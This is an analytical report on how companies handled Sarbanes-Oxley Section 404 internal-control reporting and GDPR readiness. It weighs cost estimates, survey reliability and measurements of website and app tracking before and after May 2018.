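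Among companies filing their first management-only report for 2020, 39.8% filed an adverse one, compared with 38.6% of the whole group. The small gap suggests that experience did not help much, though the comparison is rough because companies leave the group when they grow, merge or fail. In financial year 2025, 76% of adverse management reports came from companies that had also reported a failure before, the highest share in twenty years, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. The adverse rate was 37.3% among smaller companies and 3.8% among the largest class of filers. Of the adverse reports, 83.6% cited too few accounting staff or too little training. A two-person finance department cannot easily separate approving payments from recording them, and another year of lead time would not have given it more staff.

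A company could disclose the same weakness for years, and for a long time the SEC rarely acted on that alone. In January 2019 it announced settlements with four companies that had reported failures for seven to ten consecutive years (SEC, 2019).

| Company | Years of reported weaknesses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 | $200,000 |
| Lifeway Foods | 9 | $100,000 |
| CytoDyn | 9 | $35,000 |
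| Digital Turbine | 7 | $100,000 |

CytoDyn had repeated nearly identical wording in its disclosures for nine years. Grupo Simec and Lifeway had also skipped the assessment for two years, breaching the duty to evaluate. The other two had disclosed their weaknesses every year, but the SEC still penalised them for failing to maintain adequate controls. "Disclosure of material weaknesses is not enough without meaningful remediation," said Melissa Hodgman of the SEC's enforcement division. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

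Between 2007 and 2018, fewer than 10% of the companies that had ever reported ineffective controls did so seven times or more, according to Audit Analytics' *SEC Enforcement Targets Ineffective Controls*. The SEC had usually raised internal controls in cases that also involved fraud or a material accounting error, so penalizing companies for weak controls alone was a departure from its usual practice. The penalties were small for a company the size of Grupo Simec, which had a market value of $4.7 billion. Its settlement also required it to hire an independent consultant.

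## What Section 404 cost and what caused the delay

When the SEC adopted the Section 404 rules in June 2003, it expected the average company to spend about $91,000 a year on them. Many larger companies spent millions. This gap became small companies' best argument for more time. Palmrose (2010), an accounting professor who had worked at the SEC, recalled that even the President and Congress were asking the agency to fix the problem. The causes of the higher costs also explain much of why companies found the work slow.

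### The $91,000 estimate

The SEC (2003) assumed that each company would need 278 hours of staff time, worth $55,647, to prepare, review and file the report, plus $35,286 of help from outside professionals. The estimate covered only management's assessment under Section 404(a), so it left out the auditor's fee. The SEC conceded that it had "limited data", and it expected many companies to spend more than the average in the first year.

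Companies' estimates of what Section 404 would cost rose quickly in 2004, according to surveys by Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance executives. In February, 321 companies expected to spend an average of $1.9 million in the first year, Compliance Week reported. By July the forecast was $3.14 million. The 217 companies that FEI polled after the first round of compliance had spent an average of $4.36 million, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*. Roughly $1.3 million of that went to auditors, which leaves about $3 million for the work that the SEC had estimated would cost $91,000. That is more than thirty times as much, but FEI's respondents had average revenues of $5 billion, so the gap is a poor guide to what a typical company paid.

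Hours are a better basis for comparison. The SEC had estimated 278 hours, about seven weeks' work for one person. In a later SEC survey, companies subject to both duties reported a median of 4,000 internal hours a year, or two people's full-time work, and a mean of 12,665. Most of them already had at least two years' experience by then. The SEC had valued staff time at about $200 an hour, more than the $121 its economists used later, so it underestimated the hours, not the hourly rate.

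The estimate was much closer for smaller companies that had to produce only management's report. In their first year after the 2007 reforms, their median cost was $162,000, although a few high costs raised the mean to $336,000.

### How far costs fell

The average compliance cost in FEI's surveys fell every year after the first. It was $3.8 million for financial year 2005, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006), $2.9 million for 2006, according to CFO, and $1.7 million for 2007 (Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008)). FEI polled a different set of companies each time, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but costs clearly fell.

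The best cost data come from a study by the SEC's own economists (SEC 2009). They invited 8,215 companies to complete a web survey in December 2008 and January 2009, and 2,907 (35%) did so, compared with about 5% in earlier surveys. Of the respondents, 2,081 were subject to both duties. The economists compared each company's costs in its last financial year before AS 5 took effect on 15 November 2007 with those in its first year after that date, and asked what it expected to spend in the year then under way.

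| Average cost for companies subject to both duties | Before the reforms | After the reforms | Expected next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff time | $1.53 million | $1.35 million | $1.22 million |
| Auditor's attestation | $0.82 million | $0.65 million | $0.58 million |
| Consultants and other vendors | $0.44 million | $0.31 million | $0.22 million |
| Software, travel and other costs | $0.16 million | $0.14 million | $0.13 million |
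| Total (mean) | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Total (median) | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $0.90 million |

The rows do not add up exactly because some respondents could not estimate every item. The totals are higher than FEI's for the same period mainly because FEI valued staff time at $50 an hour; the hours were almost identical in the two surveys. The $2.87 million is what companies paid in the last year before the reforms, when about three-quarters of them were in at least their third year of compliance. CFO mistakenly described it as the cost of first complying.

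Companies volunteered for the survey, so those with the worst experience might have been the most likely to answer. To check for this, the economists telephoned a random sample of 500 companies to encourage them to take part, and those companies' answers were much like everyone else's. The audit fees that small companies reported also closely matched their public filings. Nobody could check the staff hours, which companies do not usually record separately.

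The 19% fall after the reforms is weaker evidence that the reforms worked, because companies had also had another year's practice. The economists therefore looked at companies with $50 million to $150 million of publicly held shares that were complying for the first time. Their mean cost was $755,150 before the reforms and $759,882 after. The auditor's part fell from $228,400 to $160,915, but internal staff costs rose by almost as much, though the rise was not statistically significant. The evidence is thin, with only 50 companies in one group and 62 in the other, but it suggests that the reforms made the audit cheaper and left the company's own first-year work about as large as before.

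Compliance became cheaper with practice. Companies of that size spent 0.79% of their assets on Section 404 in the first year, 0.58% in the second and 0.55% in the third, after which the figure stopped falling. The economists concluded that companies had absorbed the start-up costs by the third year. Late filing among larger companies also took until the third year to return to its old level, so the adjustment took about as long by both measures.

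### What made the work slow and expensive

The best-documented cause is that part of the cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies. In the SEC's survey, companies with more than $700 million of shares in public hands spent 0.14% of their assets in the first year, less than a fifth of the share that the small ones spent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found the same pattern in 2006 using audit fees, and RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces its figures:

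| Market value | Median audit fees as a share of revenue, 2003 | 2004, companies not reporting on controls | 2004, companies reporting on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64% | 0.79% | 1.14% |
| $75 million to $250 million | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.56% |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.13% |

The smallest companies were already paying about nine times as large a share of revenue as the largest before Section 404 applied, and the ratio was about the same afterwards. Section 404 enlarged a disadvantage that small listed companies already had. Fixed costs do not by themselves mean that a company needs more time. They affected the deadlines mostly indirectly, by giving small companies a good reason to lobby.

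There is almost as much evidence that auditors tested too much under AS 2, the first auditing standard. Each year some companies became subject to the attestation for the first time, so their fees reflect the standard but not the company's own experience with it. The SEC's economists cite a study by Kinney and Shepardson in which these companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006. In 2007, under AS 5, they rose by 54%. Auditors were also getting better at the work, which may explain why the increases shrank slowly up to 2006, but the drop in 2007 is too sharp to be explained by that alone. FEI's figures also fit, since attestation fees fell by only 0.8% in 2006, as CFO reported, while companies' total compliance costs fell by 23%.

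The SEC's reasons for the extensions show that the lack of guidance for managers delayed the deadlines. There is less evidence that it made the work itself take longer. Nearly all the companies that answered the SEC's optional questions on the guidance had used it, and most found it useful. But among companies that produced only management's report, the mean cost did not fall by a statistically significant amount once they had the guidance, and the median cost rose. This comparison is weak because the smaller companies that could report costs from before the reforms had started early, before they learned of the extension.

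A shortage of auditors and accountants probably slowed many companies, but its effect is hard to measure. The SEC cited the shortage when it gave companies more time, and many of the companies that failed the first assessment lacked trained accounting staff. The GAO also found small companies whose accountants spent up to 90% of their time on compliance, according to Fox News. Higher audit fees are not proof of a shortage, because excessive testing would also raise them. Fees rose from 0.64% of revenue to 0.79% even at small companies that did not yet report on their controls, which may be a sign that auditors were short of time for all their clients, but other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley could also have caused the increase.

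The evidence is weakest on the role of older, undocumented systems. The legal scholar John Coates argued in 2007 that Section 404 gave companies a new incentive to spend money on controls that the law already required. The SEC's economists accepted that some of the reported cost might be "deferred maintenance", work that companies should have done years before. This would explain why costs were highest at the start and why poor documentation was common among companies that failed the first assessment. But no one has separated the cost of this work from the cost of the assessment.

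### Companies on either side of $75 million

A company with $76 million of shares in public hands is much like one with $74 million, but in 2004 only the larger of the two had to comply. If audit fees jump at the $75 million threshold, the legal duty is the most likely cause. Comparing all companies that complied with all those that did not would mislead, because the companies that complied were larger and differed in many other ways.

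Peter Iliev, a finance researcher, used this design in a 2010 Journal of Finance paper that focused on companies between $50 million and $100 million. In the first year, audit fees roughly doubled at the small companies that had to comply, and their market value fell relative to companies just below the threshold. His result is stronger evidence on cost than any survey, because audit fees are public and no one had to estimate how much of the bill was due to Section 404.

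The result applies only to companies near the $75 million line in the first year, when auditors were still using AS 2, so it is not direct evidence about Microsoft or a company with $5 million of shares. It measures what the duty cost, not whether the same companies would have paid less with another year to prepare. Companies above the line also had to file their annual reports sooner, so some of the extra fee may have paid for a faster audit.

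The design also fails if companies can choose their side of the line, and Iliev found signs that some did. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) studies this behavior. The SEC measured a company's size once a year, on the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. Until December 2005, a company that crossed the line could leave the larger category only if its revenue and the value of its publicly held shares both stayed below $25 million for two years. Exempt companies therefore had a strong reason to stay under $75 million, while similar companies that had already crossed the line had almost none.

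In the 2008 draft of the paper, Gao and colleagues compared the two groups from June 2003 to the end of 2005, then made the same comparison for January 1999 to September 2001, when the threshold did not exist. They attributed only the change in the difference between the groups to the rule. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between smaller and larger companies. The data covered 6,946 company-years, all with a market value of $150 million or less.

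Exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have less than $75 million of shares in public hands a year later. The average for the whole sample was 77%. Companies closest to the limit, with at least $45 million, changed most. Compared with smaller exempt companies, they cut investment by 3.3% of total assets, were 3.2 points more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4%. Exempt companies also released more bad news in the second quarter, just before the date when their size was measured, and were more likely to report lower earnings, which recovered in the third quarter. This pattern looks like deliberate timing, though the finding on news rests on only 175 observations.

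Gao and colleagues could not tell from their data whether managers were saving shareholders a wasteful expense or avoiding scrutiny of themselves. Staying small also let a company avoid the faster filing deadlines. The cuts in investment were still a cost of the exemption, and the surveys left them out because they counted only what companies spent on compliance.

### Costs twenty years on

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives the latest official figures. The GAO followed the audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption from the attestation between 2019 and 2023. In the year of the change, fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. They had risen by $80,000 the year before, probably because some companies paid for a trial assessment, and rose by only $47,000 the year after. After adjusting for revenue, companies subject to the attestation paid 19% more than exempt ones. The GAO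 warned that its sample does not represent all listed companies.

A 13% rise is far below the rises of 54% in 2007 and 114% in 2004. The samples and methods differ, but the gap is large enough that the cost of starting to comply probably did fall. Auditors now have a settled standard and years of practice, and growing companies can anticipate reaching the threshold.

One audit committee member told the GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at a company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and its audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the demands of the PCAOB, which inspects auditors' work. PCAOB officials replied that its auditing standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. In annual surveys by the consultancy Protiviti, companies' internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023.

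### Whether the benefits justified the cost

In testimony to a House committee, Cunningham (2025) argued that a company with strong controls can still have serious errors in its accounts, while one with weak controls can have accurate accounts. Yet Sarbanes-Oxley gives the audit of controls the same status as the audit of the accounts. Investors seemed at first to share the critics' doubts. Two studies cited by Gao and colleagues found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced extensions, though the rise may have reflected hope of a permanent exemption as much as relief at the delay.

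Executives were divided about the benefits. In the SEC's survey, 73% thought Section 404 had improved their company's controls, 49% that it had improved financial reporting and 48% that it had helped to prevent or detect fraud. Most of those who answered an optional question comparing costs and benefits thought the costs were greater, although larger companies were more favourable. Executives have an interest in complaining about a rule that binds them, so the share who reported better controls is notable. The SEC's staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of accounts, who generally valued the reports and thought an auditor's opinion added discipline.

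Restatements are a more objective test, and the evidence from them is mixed. The GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies restated their accounts more often than others, which is consistent with the early fall among companies subject to Section 404. In 2011 the SEC's staff also concluded that accounts were more reliable when an auditor had examined the controls, according to Compliance Week. But SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show hardly any difference between small exempt companies, 2.5% of which made a material restatement each year, and the next size up, which had to obtain an attestation and restated at a rate of 2.7%. Recently listed companies with a temporary exemption had the highest rate, 4.0%, but they are also young and fast-changing, which could by itself explain the difference.

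Auditors catch some problems in advance. In a 2023 study that the GAO reviewed, 34% of companies that later had to correct their accounts had been warned by their auditor about their controls, either during the period of the error or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the error was public. Attestation therefore gives investors some protection, but much less than they might expect from its price and prominence.

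## What organisations said about their GDPR readiness

Most of the evidence on who was ready for the GDPR by 25 May 2018 comes from surveys. Law firms, consultancies, software companies and professional associations ran many of them, and the results conflicted. A month before the deadline, MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) compared four surveys published in the same week and found no consensus.

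Six surveys give an idea of how much GDPR readiness varied. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery sponsored the Ponemon Institute's *The Race to GDPR* (2018). Three surveys came from technology companies: SAS's *With GDPR deadline fast approaching, less than half ready for audit* (2018), IBM's *The end of the beginning* and TrustArc's *GDPR Compliance Status* (2018). The consultancy Deloitte surveyed organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ISACA's *GDPR* (2018) surveyed that association's members, over half of whom work in IT audit or security. Only TrustArc's survey was conducted after the deadline.

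| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | February 2018 | 1,003 IT, legal, compliance and privacy staff, US and Europe | When will your organisation be "satisfied with its efforts" to comply? | 52% by the deadline, 40% later, 8% did not know |
| SAS | February 2018 | 183 people preparing their organisations, worldwide | Will you be compliant, or ready for an audit, by the deadline? | 46% yes |
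| IBM | February to April 2018 | 1,500 executives in charge of GDPR preparations, worldwide | Will you be fully compliant by the deadline? | 36% yes, 47% had begun, 18% had not |
| ISACA | 16 to 23 April 2018 | 3,817 members, worldwide | When will you be 100% compliant? | 29% by the deadline, 40% later, 31% did not know |
| Deloitte | Before May 2018 | Sample size not stated | Will you be fully compliant by the deadline? | 15% yes |
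| TrustArc | 4 to 15 June 2018 | 600 IT, legal and privacy staff, US and EU, companies with 500 or more employees | Are you compliant now? | 20% yes, 53% were implementing, 27% had not started implementing |

### Why the results range from 15% to 52%

The surveys measured compliance by different standards. McDermott Will & Emery announced that 52% of companies expected to be compliant on time, but Ponemon's questionnaire had asked a softer question, which was when they would be "satisfied with" their efforts. Only 26% of the same respondents rated their confidence in meeting the deadline at 7 or more out of 10, so at least half of those who expected to be satisfied gave a lower rating. Deloitte asked about full compliance and found that most organisations were aiming for a "risk-based, defensible position" instead. A company with that aim would not count as compliant in Deloitte's survey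 but could in Ponemon's.

Sponsors could also choose which answer to publicise. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported in April 2018 that 83% of more than 1,000 respondents did not feel "very prepared". Another Cloud Security Alliance page, on what appears to be the same survey, reported that 70% were somewhat or very confident of being ready by the deadline. Accounts of the SAS result also differ. SAS described its 46% as organisations that would be ready for an audit, while Software Magazine's *SAS Releases Survey on GDPR* (2018) described them as organisations that expected to be compliant. IT Security Guru (2018) gave the figure as 49%, a difference of about five people in a sample of 183.

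Part of the gap between the ISACA and Ponemon figures comes from respondents who did not know when their organisation would comply. They were almost a third of ISACA's respondents and 8% of Ponemon's. Excluding them raises ISACA's figure to 42% and Ponemon's to 57%, which narrows the gap from 23 points to 15.

Many respondents were also poorly placed to judge. Of the ISACA members who gave their job, a third worked in audit and 1% in privacy. In Ponemon's sample, 17% said they were "not familiar" with the GDPR. Ponemon had approached 29,674 people and used replies from 3.4% of them. That is a poor response rate, but the other surveys' rates may have been no higher. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reviewed twelve readiness surveys in *Timelines for GDPR Compliance*, and only Ponemon's reported a response rate.

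Most of the surveys' sponsors sold legal advice, software or consulting to companies that were not ready, so they had a reason to publicise low figures. This probably made companies look less ready than they were, but not in every case. *28% of Organizations Not Completely Prepared for GDPR* (StorageNewsletter, 2018) reports that only 28% of the trade show visitors questioned by Imperva, a security company, did not feel completely compliant. Fewer than half of the same visitors were very confident of passing an audit. Many visitors evidently claimed compliance without having to prove it.

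The IAPP pooled its twelve surveys, which had 10,247 respondents between September 2016 and July 2018. About 41% of organisations were fully compliant by the deadline or expected to be, and another 32% were partly compliant. The IAPP was too generous in calling this one of the most accurate pictures to date, because no two surveys used the same wording, the analysis merged 28 different answers into five categories, and more than half of the respondents were ISACA members. Pooling reduces random error, but it does not correct systematic faults, which were the main ones in these surveys.

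### What organisations said after the deadline

In a June 2018 TrustArc survey, 27% of companies in the EU outside the UK said they were compliant, compared with 21% in the UK and 12% in the US. These figures are probably too high, because 20% of all respondents said they were compliant overall but only 13% said they were compliant in managing the risk from vendors. Nearly every company with 500 employees uses vendors that handle personal data, so some respondents must have overlooked duties they had not finished.

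TrustArc found that 74% of its respondents expected to be fully compliant by the end of 2018, and 93% by the end of 2019. Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019) suggests that these forecasts were far too hopeful. Capgemini surveyed 1,100 senior executives in June 2019, and 28% said their organisations were compliant. Another 30% said they were close.

Capgemini contrasted its 28% compliance figure with a survey from the previous year, in which 78% expected to be prepared by the deadline. The 50-point gap probably exaggerates how badly companies misjudged their progress. It compares two separate surveys, as eMarketer's *Companies in Select Countries that Expected to Be GDPR Compliant* (2019) shows, and "prepared" is an easier claim to make than "compliant". The 78% is also far above every forecast in the table. A company that was close to compliance in 2019 might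 well have called itself prepared in 2018, and counting such companies reduces the gap to 20 points.

In the IAPP's annual survey with the accounting firm EY, the share of respondents who rated their organisations at or near full GDPR compliance hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, although reports of the results suggested a steep fall. In 2018, 44% of privacy professionals in organisations subject to the GDPR rated their compliance between 8 and 10 out of 10 (IAPP 2018), which the law firm Pinsent Masons reported as 44% being "entirely compliant". In 2019, 9% reported full compliance and another 36% called their organisations "very compliant", for a total of 45%, but the IAPP's headline was *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019). The IAPP's respondents are also an unusual group, because it recruited them for its 2021 survey through its own newsletter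 (IAPP 2021), whose readers probably work for organisations that take privacy more seriously than most.

Questions about a single duty are more informative than questions about overall compliance, because respondents have less room to interpret them. *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018* (2018), also from the IAPP, found that 15% of respondents subject to the GDPR had prepared no records of processing and 19% did not know whether they had any. A few may have qualified for the exemption for small organisations. Mikkelsen, Soller and colleagues (2019) reported in *GDPR compliance since May 2018* that only 25% of the companies surveyed by their consultancy, McKinsey, said they could report a breach within 72 hours. As many as half felt at least somewhat unprepared and were relying on temporary controls and manual processes. Most companies compiled their processing records by sending questionnaires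 to their own staff, an exercise they would have to repeat regularly to keep the records current. McKinsey gave no sample size and sells advice on this subject, but the finding is plausible because it is specific about what companies had put off.

The most recent comparable figures come from Ireland, where the law firm McCann FitzGerald and the accounting firm Mazars have surveyed organisations every year since before the deadline. In November 2018, 84% were satisfied that they were "materially compliant", according to Irish Tech News' *Irish businesses taking GDPR compliance in their stride* (2018). The later surveys offered a scale of answers:

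| Year | Fully compliant | Materially compliant | Somewhat compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| 2020 | 13% | 67% | 17% |
| 2024 | 15% | 58% | 25% |

The first two rows come from McCann FitzGerald's *GDPR Survey 2021* (2021) and the last from Forvis Mazars' *Only 15% of Irish firms 'fully compliant' with GDPR* (2024). The combined share of fully and materially compliant organisations reached 88% in McCann FitzGerald's *GDPR Survey 2022* (2022) before falling back to 73%. The fall may reflect a different mix of respondents or a better understanding of what the law demands. Six years after the deadline, few organisations considered themselves fully compliant.

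Full compliance may be too strict a test, since the GDPR's duties never end. "The GDPR is not something you will ever be done with," Michaela Angonius of the telecoms company Telia told Capgemini. In the IAPP's 2018 survey, 19% of those short of full compliance expected never to reach it. Section 404 is more lenient, because a company with minor faults in its controls can still declare them effective, so "materially compliant" is the closer equivalent. By that measure, 24% of Irish organisations fell short in 2019, compared with 16% of larger American companies in their first year under Section 404 and perhaps 21% of smaller ones. The comparison is rough because no auditor checked the Irish organisations' answers, but the two laws look much more alike on this measure than headlines about the GDPR suggest.

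### What holds up

In every survey in the table that asked about full compliance, well under half of organisations said they had reached it or would by the deadline. Even on Ponemon's softer question, 48% were late or unsure. Most organisations were therefore very likely not fully compliant on 25 May 2018. It is much less certain how many were far from compliant. Only 7% of the IAPP's respondents in 2018 rated themselves 0 to 2 out of 10, while 49% rated themselves 3 to 7, so most of those who fell short had probably done a good part of the work.

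Comparisons within a single survey are also fairly reliable, because every respondent answered the same question. European organisations were ahead of American ones in the Ponemon, SAS and TrustArc surveys. In the Ponemon survey, 41% of European respondents rated their readiness at 7 or more out of 10, compared with 29% of American respondents. Europe's lead is unsurprising, since European organisations had been subject to the 1995 directive. American companies ranked first in Capgemini's 2019 survey, with 35% compliant, so the European lead may not have lasted.

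Size probably mattered too. In Ponemon's survey, 60% of companies with 5,001 to 25,000 employees expected to comply by the deadline, compared with 44% of those with fewer than 500 and 50% of those with more than 75,000. The pattern is plausible, since small companies lack specialist staff and the largest have more systems to search, but it appears in only one survey. The evidence on regulated industries is mixed. Ponemon found financial companies well ahead of retailers, while TrustArc found almost no difference between highly regulated companies and the rest.

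TrustArc also asked some of the same questions in August 2017 and June 2018. In those ten months, the share of American and British companies that were fully compliant rose from 3% to 16%, and the share that had begun or finished implementation rose from under 40% to about 70%. Organisations did a great deal of work in the final year, but progress after the deadline was much slower, judging by the IAPP and Irish figures.

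### What held organisations back

The obstacle respondents named most often was finding the personal data they held. ISACA's members could choose several obstacles, and 59% chose data discovery and mapping, or finding out what personal data the organisation holds, where, and why. It ranked first in every industry except aerospace. Data discovery also tied for first among the difficulties reported by executives in IBM's survey, and SAS's respondents ranked finding stored personal data first. IBM and SAS sell data software and so have an interest in this result, but the Ponemon survey, which a law firm paid for, supports it. In February 2018, three months before the deadline, 65% of Ponemon's respondents said their organisation had not carried out an inventory of its EU personal data.

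An organisation that starts its inventory of personal data late will also be late with much of the other work, including deleting data, answering requests for copies and reporting breaches. Old computer systems make the inventory harder. They were the most common barrier in Capgemini's survey, named by 38% of executives, ahead of the complexity of the law (36%) and cost (33%).

Competing priorities came second in ISACA's list, at 47%, followed by staff training (45%) and cooperation between departments (42%). Cost was lower, at 32%. Although 69% of the same respondents said their executives had made compliance a priority, many organisations evidently still could not get enough of their staff's time. TrustArc's respondents named a shortage of qualified staff as one of their main difficulties, and 87% needed outside help.

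Respondents to TrustArc's survey ranked the law's complexity as the greatest challenge. In Ponemon's survey, 47% said their organisation did not understand what it needed to do. Of the executives IBM surveyed, 44% worried that the EU might modify or replace the GDPR in the near future, although its text had been final for two years. Similar complaints continued in 2023, when 45% of Irish organisations said that the authorities interpreted the law in ways that made compliance harder (Forvis Mazars 2023).

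Ponemon also asked how difficult each duty was. The table gives the share of respondents who rated it 7 or more out of 10.

| Duty | Rated very difficult |
|---|---|
| Preparing to report breaches | 83% |
| Letting people move their data to another provider | 83% |
| Deleting data on request | 82% |
| Making an inventory of data | 76% |
| Obtaining and managing consent | 64% |
| Assessing the impact of risky processing | 37% |
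| Establishing a legitimate interest | 24% |
| Keeping records of processing | 23% |
| Appointing a data protection officer | 8% |

Respondents found it much easier to write a document or appoint an officer than to change how their systems and staff worked, and they did the easier parts first. Among those who said they understood the requirements, 92% were appointing a data protection officer, but only 41% were investing in new technology. TrustArc's respondents were likewise furthest ahead with policies and cookie consent, which customers can see, and furthest behind with vendors and international transfers. Degeling and colleagues similarly found that websites rewrote their privacy policies without reducing tracking. The surveys disagree about records of processing, which Deloitte's respondents ranked as the third most difficult requirement. They may have counted the work of finding the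 data as part of keeping the records.

### When the work began

Organisations had two years to prepare, but many used much less. In ISACA's survey, a month before the deadline, 14% of respondents said their organisation had begun more than two years earlier and 40% said within the past year. Another 22% said within the past six months, 4% said their organisation had not started and 19% did not know. The survey had no option for organisations that had begun between one and two years earlier, and some of them probably chose "in the past 1 year". This does not affect the figures for late starters, which show that at least a quarter of organisations had begun within the past six months or had not started.

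The figures for the earliest starters are less convincing. More respondents from Latin America (24%) than from the EU (17%) said they had begun more than two years earlier, which is odd for a European law. At most 177 Latin American members took part, so the difference may be due to chance. Some European companies were paying attention early. The *GDPR Readiness Survey Report*, by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, and the software company AvePoint, covers 223 organisations, most of them multinationals, that responded to a survey launched in May 2016, the month the law entered into force.

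Other surveys also show a late start. In August 2017, nine months before the deadline, more than 60% of TrustArc's American and British respondents had not begun implementation. Only 45% of SAS's respondents had a structured plan in 2017, and only 58% had one by February 2018. In IBM's survey, conducted between February and April 2018, 18% had not begun.

Hopes of an extension probably explain less of this delay than of the delay among small American companies under Section 404, because the EU never moved the GDPR's date. More likely, organisations put off the work because it was costly and brought no immediate reward while the deadline was far away.

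This makes it hard to interpret Ponemon's finding that 55% of respondents listed "too little time" among their top three barriers. Some had probably started late, so their answer is not evidence that two years was too short. Others may have started early and still run out of time because of old systems or unclear rules. ISACA asked organisations when they had begun and when they would finish, but its published results do not link the two answers, so they cannot show how long organisations that started promptly needed.

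Starting late also affected the quality of the work. According to Mikkelsen and colleagues, many late starters had no time to test their new procedures or rehearse their response to a breach before the law applied. Some then waited to see how many requests customers would make before choosing permanent software. This was a sensible way to avoid buying the wrong system, but it left staff handling the requests by hand a year after the deadline.

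## What websites and apps did before and after May 2018

The survey respondents who admitted leaving GDPR compliance late were probably telling the truth, because researchers who monitored websites saw the same rush. Degeling and colleagues scanned more than 6,500 popular sites and found that half updated their privacy policies in May 2018. Older versions saved in the Internet Archive showed that more than 60% of the policies had not changed in 2016 or 2017. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

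The 60% figure is rough because it rests on only about 800 policies for each of those years. The archived policies show that companies published late, but not that they started late, since a company that spent 2017 tracing its data would still publish its new policy last. They are evidence of late preparation only when combined with the surveys, in which at least a quarter of organisations had begun within the past six months or not at all.

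Progress slowed sharply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6% in January to 84.5% at the end of May, then rose about one more point by October. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% at the end of May and 63.2% in October. Of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January, 350 had added one by the end of May. The other 931 were in breach of a duty that a competent lawyer could have met in a few days, and few of them added a policy in the following months.

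*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) found a similar rush. More than 45% of the 6,278 English-language policies it studied, from inside and outside the EU, changed between March and July 2018. The study also used software to check the policies against seven requirements from the UK regulator's guidance. On average across those requirements, 15.1% of the EU policies improved and 10.3% got worse, and many still lacked several key elements. The EU policies also grew by about a third, although the GDPR asks for concise notices.

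### Outside vendors, dropped and restored

Most websites rely on other companies to sell advertising space, count visitors or play videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors' servers as the page loads, so researchers can list the vendors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, did this for more than 27,000 popular sites, 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using a browser that appeared to be in France.

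The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of 15%. Three-quarters of the fall came between the scan of 23 and 24 May and the next one, which began on the day of the deadline. Sites cut advertising vendors most, by 24%. By the end of the year the overall average had returned to its earlier level, though sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors than before the deadline.

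Sites can remove a vendor from a page or restore it quickly. Most evidently needed days to remove vendors, and did not start earlier despite two years' notice. The rebound is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues point out that authorities imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so sites may have concluded that they had cut more than they needed to. But vendor use had been growing for years, by 6% in the year before the deadline, so a return to the old level could still leave it lower than it would have been without the law. The researchers had no control group, since sites outside Europe must also comply if they target Europeans, and they made only one scan before the deadline. They place most weight on the first week's drop, which is too sudden for a general trend to explain.

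Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in tracking between January and June 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of this size. But they counted only services on an ad blocker's list, and the average site used 3.5 of these. A 15% cut would have removed about half a tracker per site, which could be too small to detect given the variation between sites.

Solomos, Ilia and colleagues (2019), in *Clash of the Trackers*, reported a larger and more lasting decline. They loaded the same 5,100 popular sites six times between September 2017 and April 2019. The typical site contacted almost ten trackers in January 2018 and about half as many by April 2019. Their own count of all the links between sites and trackers is less impressive:

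| Scan | Links between sites and trackers |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | 74,037 |
| January 2018 | 86,875 |
| Mid-May 2018 | 81,717 |
| Early June 2018 | 76,077 |
| November 2018 | 71,481 |
| April 2019 | 72,722 |

The total fell by 7% across the deadline and by 16% from January 2018 to April 2019, so the most heavily tracked sites probably cut far less than the typical one. Measured from September 2017, the total fell by only 2%. Solomos and colleagues do not determine whether the GDPR or the general evolution of online tracking caused the decline.

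### Tracking inside apps

App developers usually include ready-made code from tracking companies. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) compared 958,270 Android apps collected in 2017 with 1,000,750 collected in early 2020, all from the UK app store while EU law still applied there. They searched each app's code for the web addresses of known trackers. The median app contained code from five tracking companies in both years, and the share with at least one tracker address rose from 88% to 91%.

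This method detects code that may never run, and it cannot tell whether an app asks permission first. Only a third of the 2017 apps were still in the store in 2020, so the comparison is mostly between different apps. A quarter of the 2020 apps had not been updated since the GDPR began to apply. Kollnig and colleagues say their data cannot establish what caused any change. Even so, if the law had led developers to remove trackers on a large scale, a comparison of two million apps should have shown it.

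*A Fait Accompli?* (2021) examined 1,201 Android apps and found that consent to tracking was widely absent. Apps that asked for consent contacted an average of 3.7 tracker addresses before the user answered and 4.2 after the user agreed. Apps that never asked contacted an average of 2.8. In many of the apps that asked, the request was a formality because tracking had already begun.

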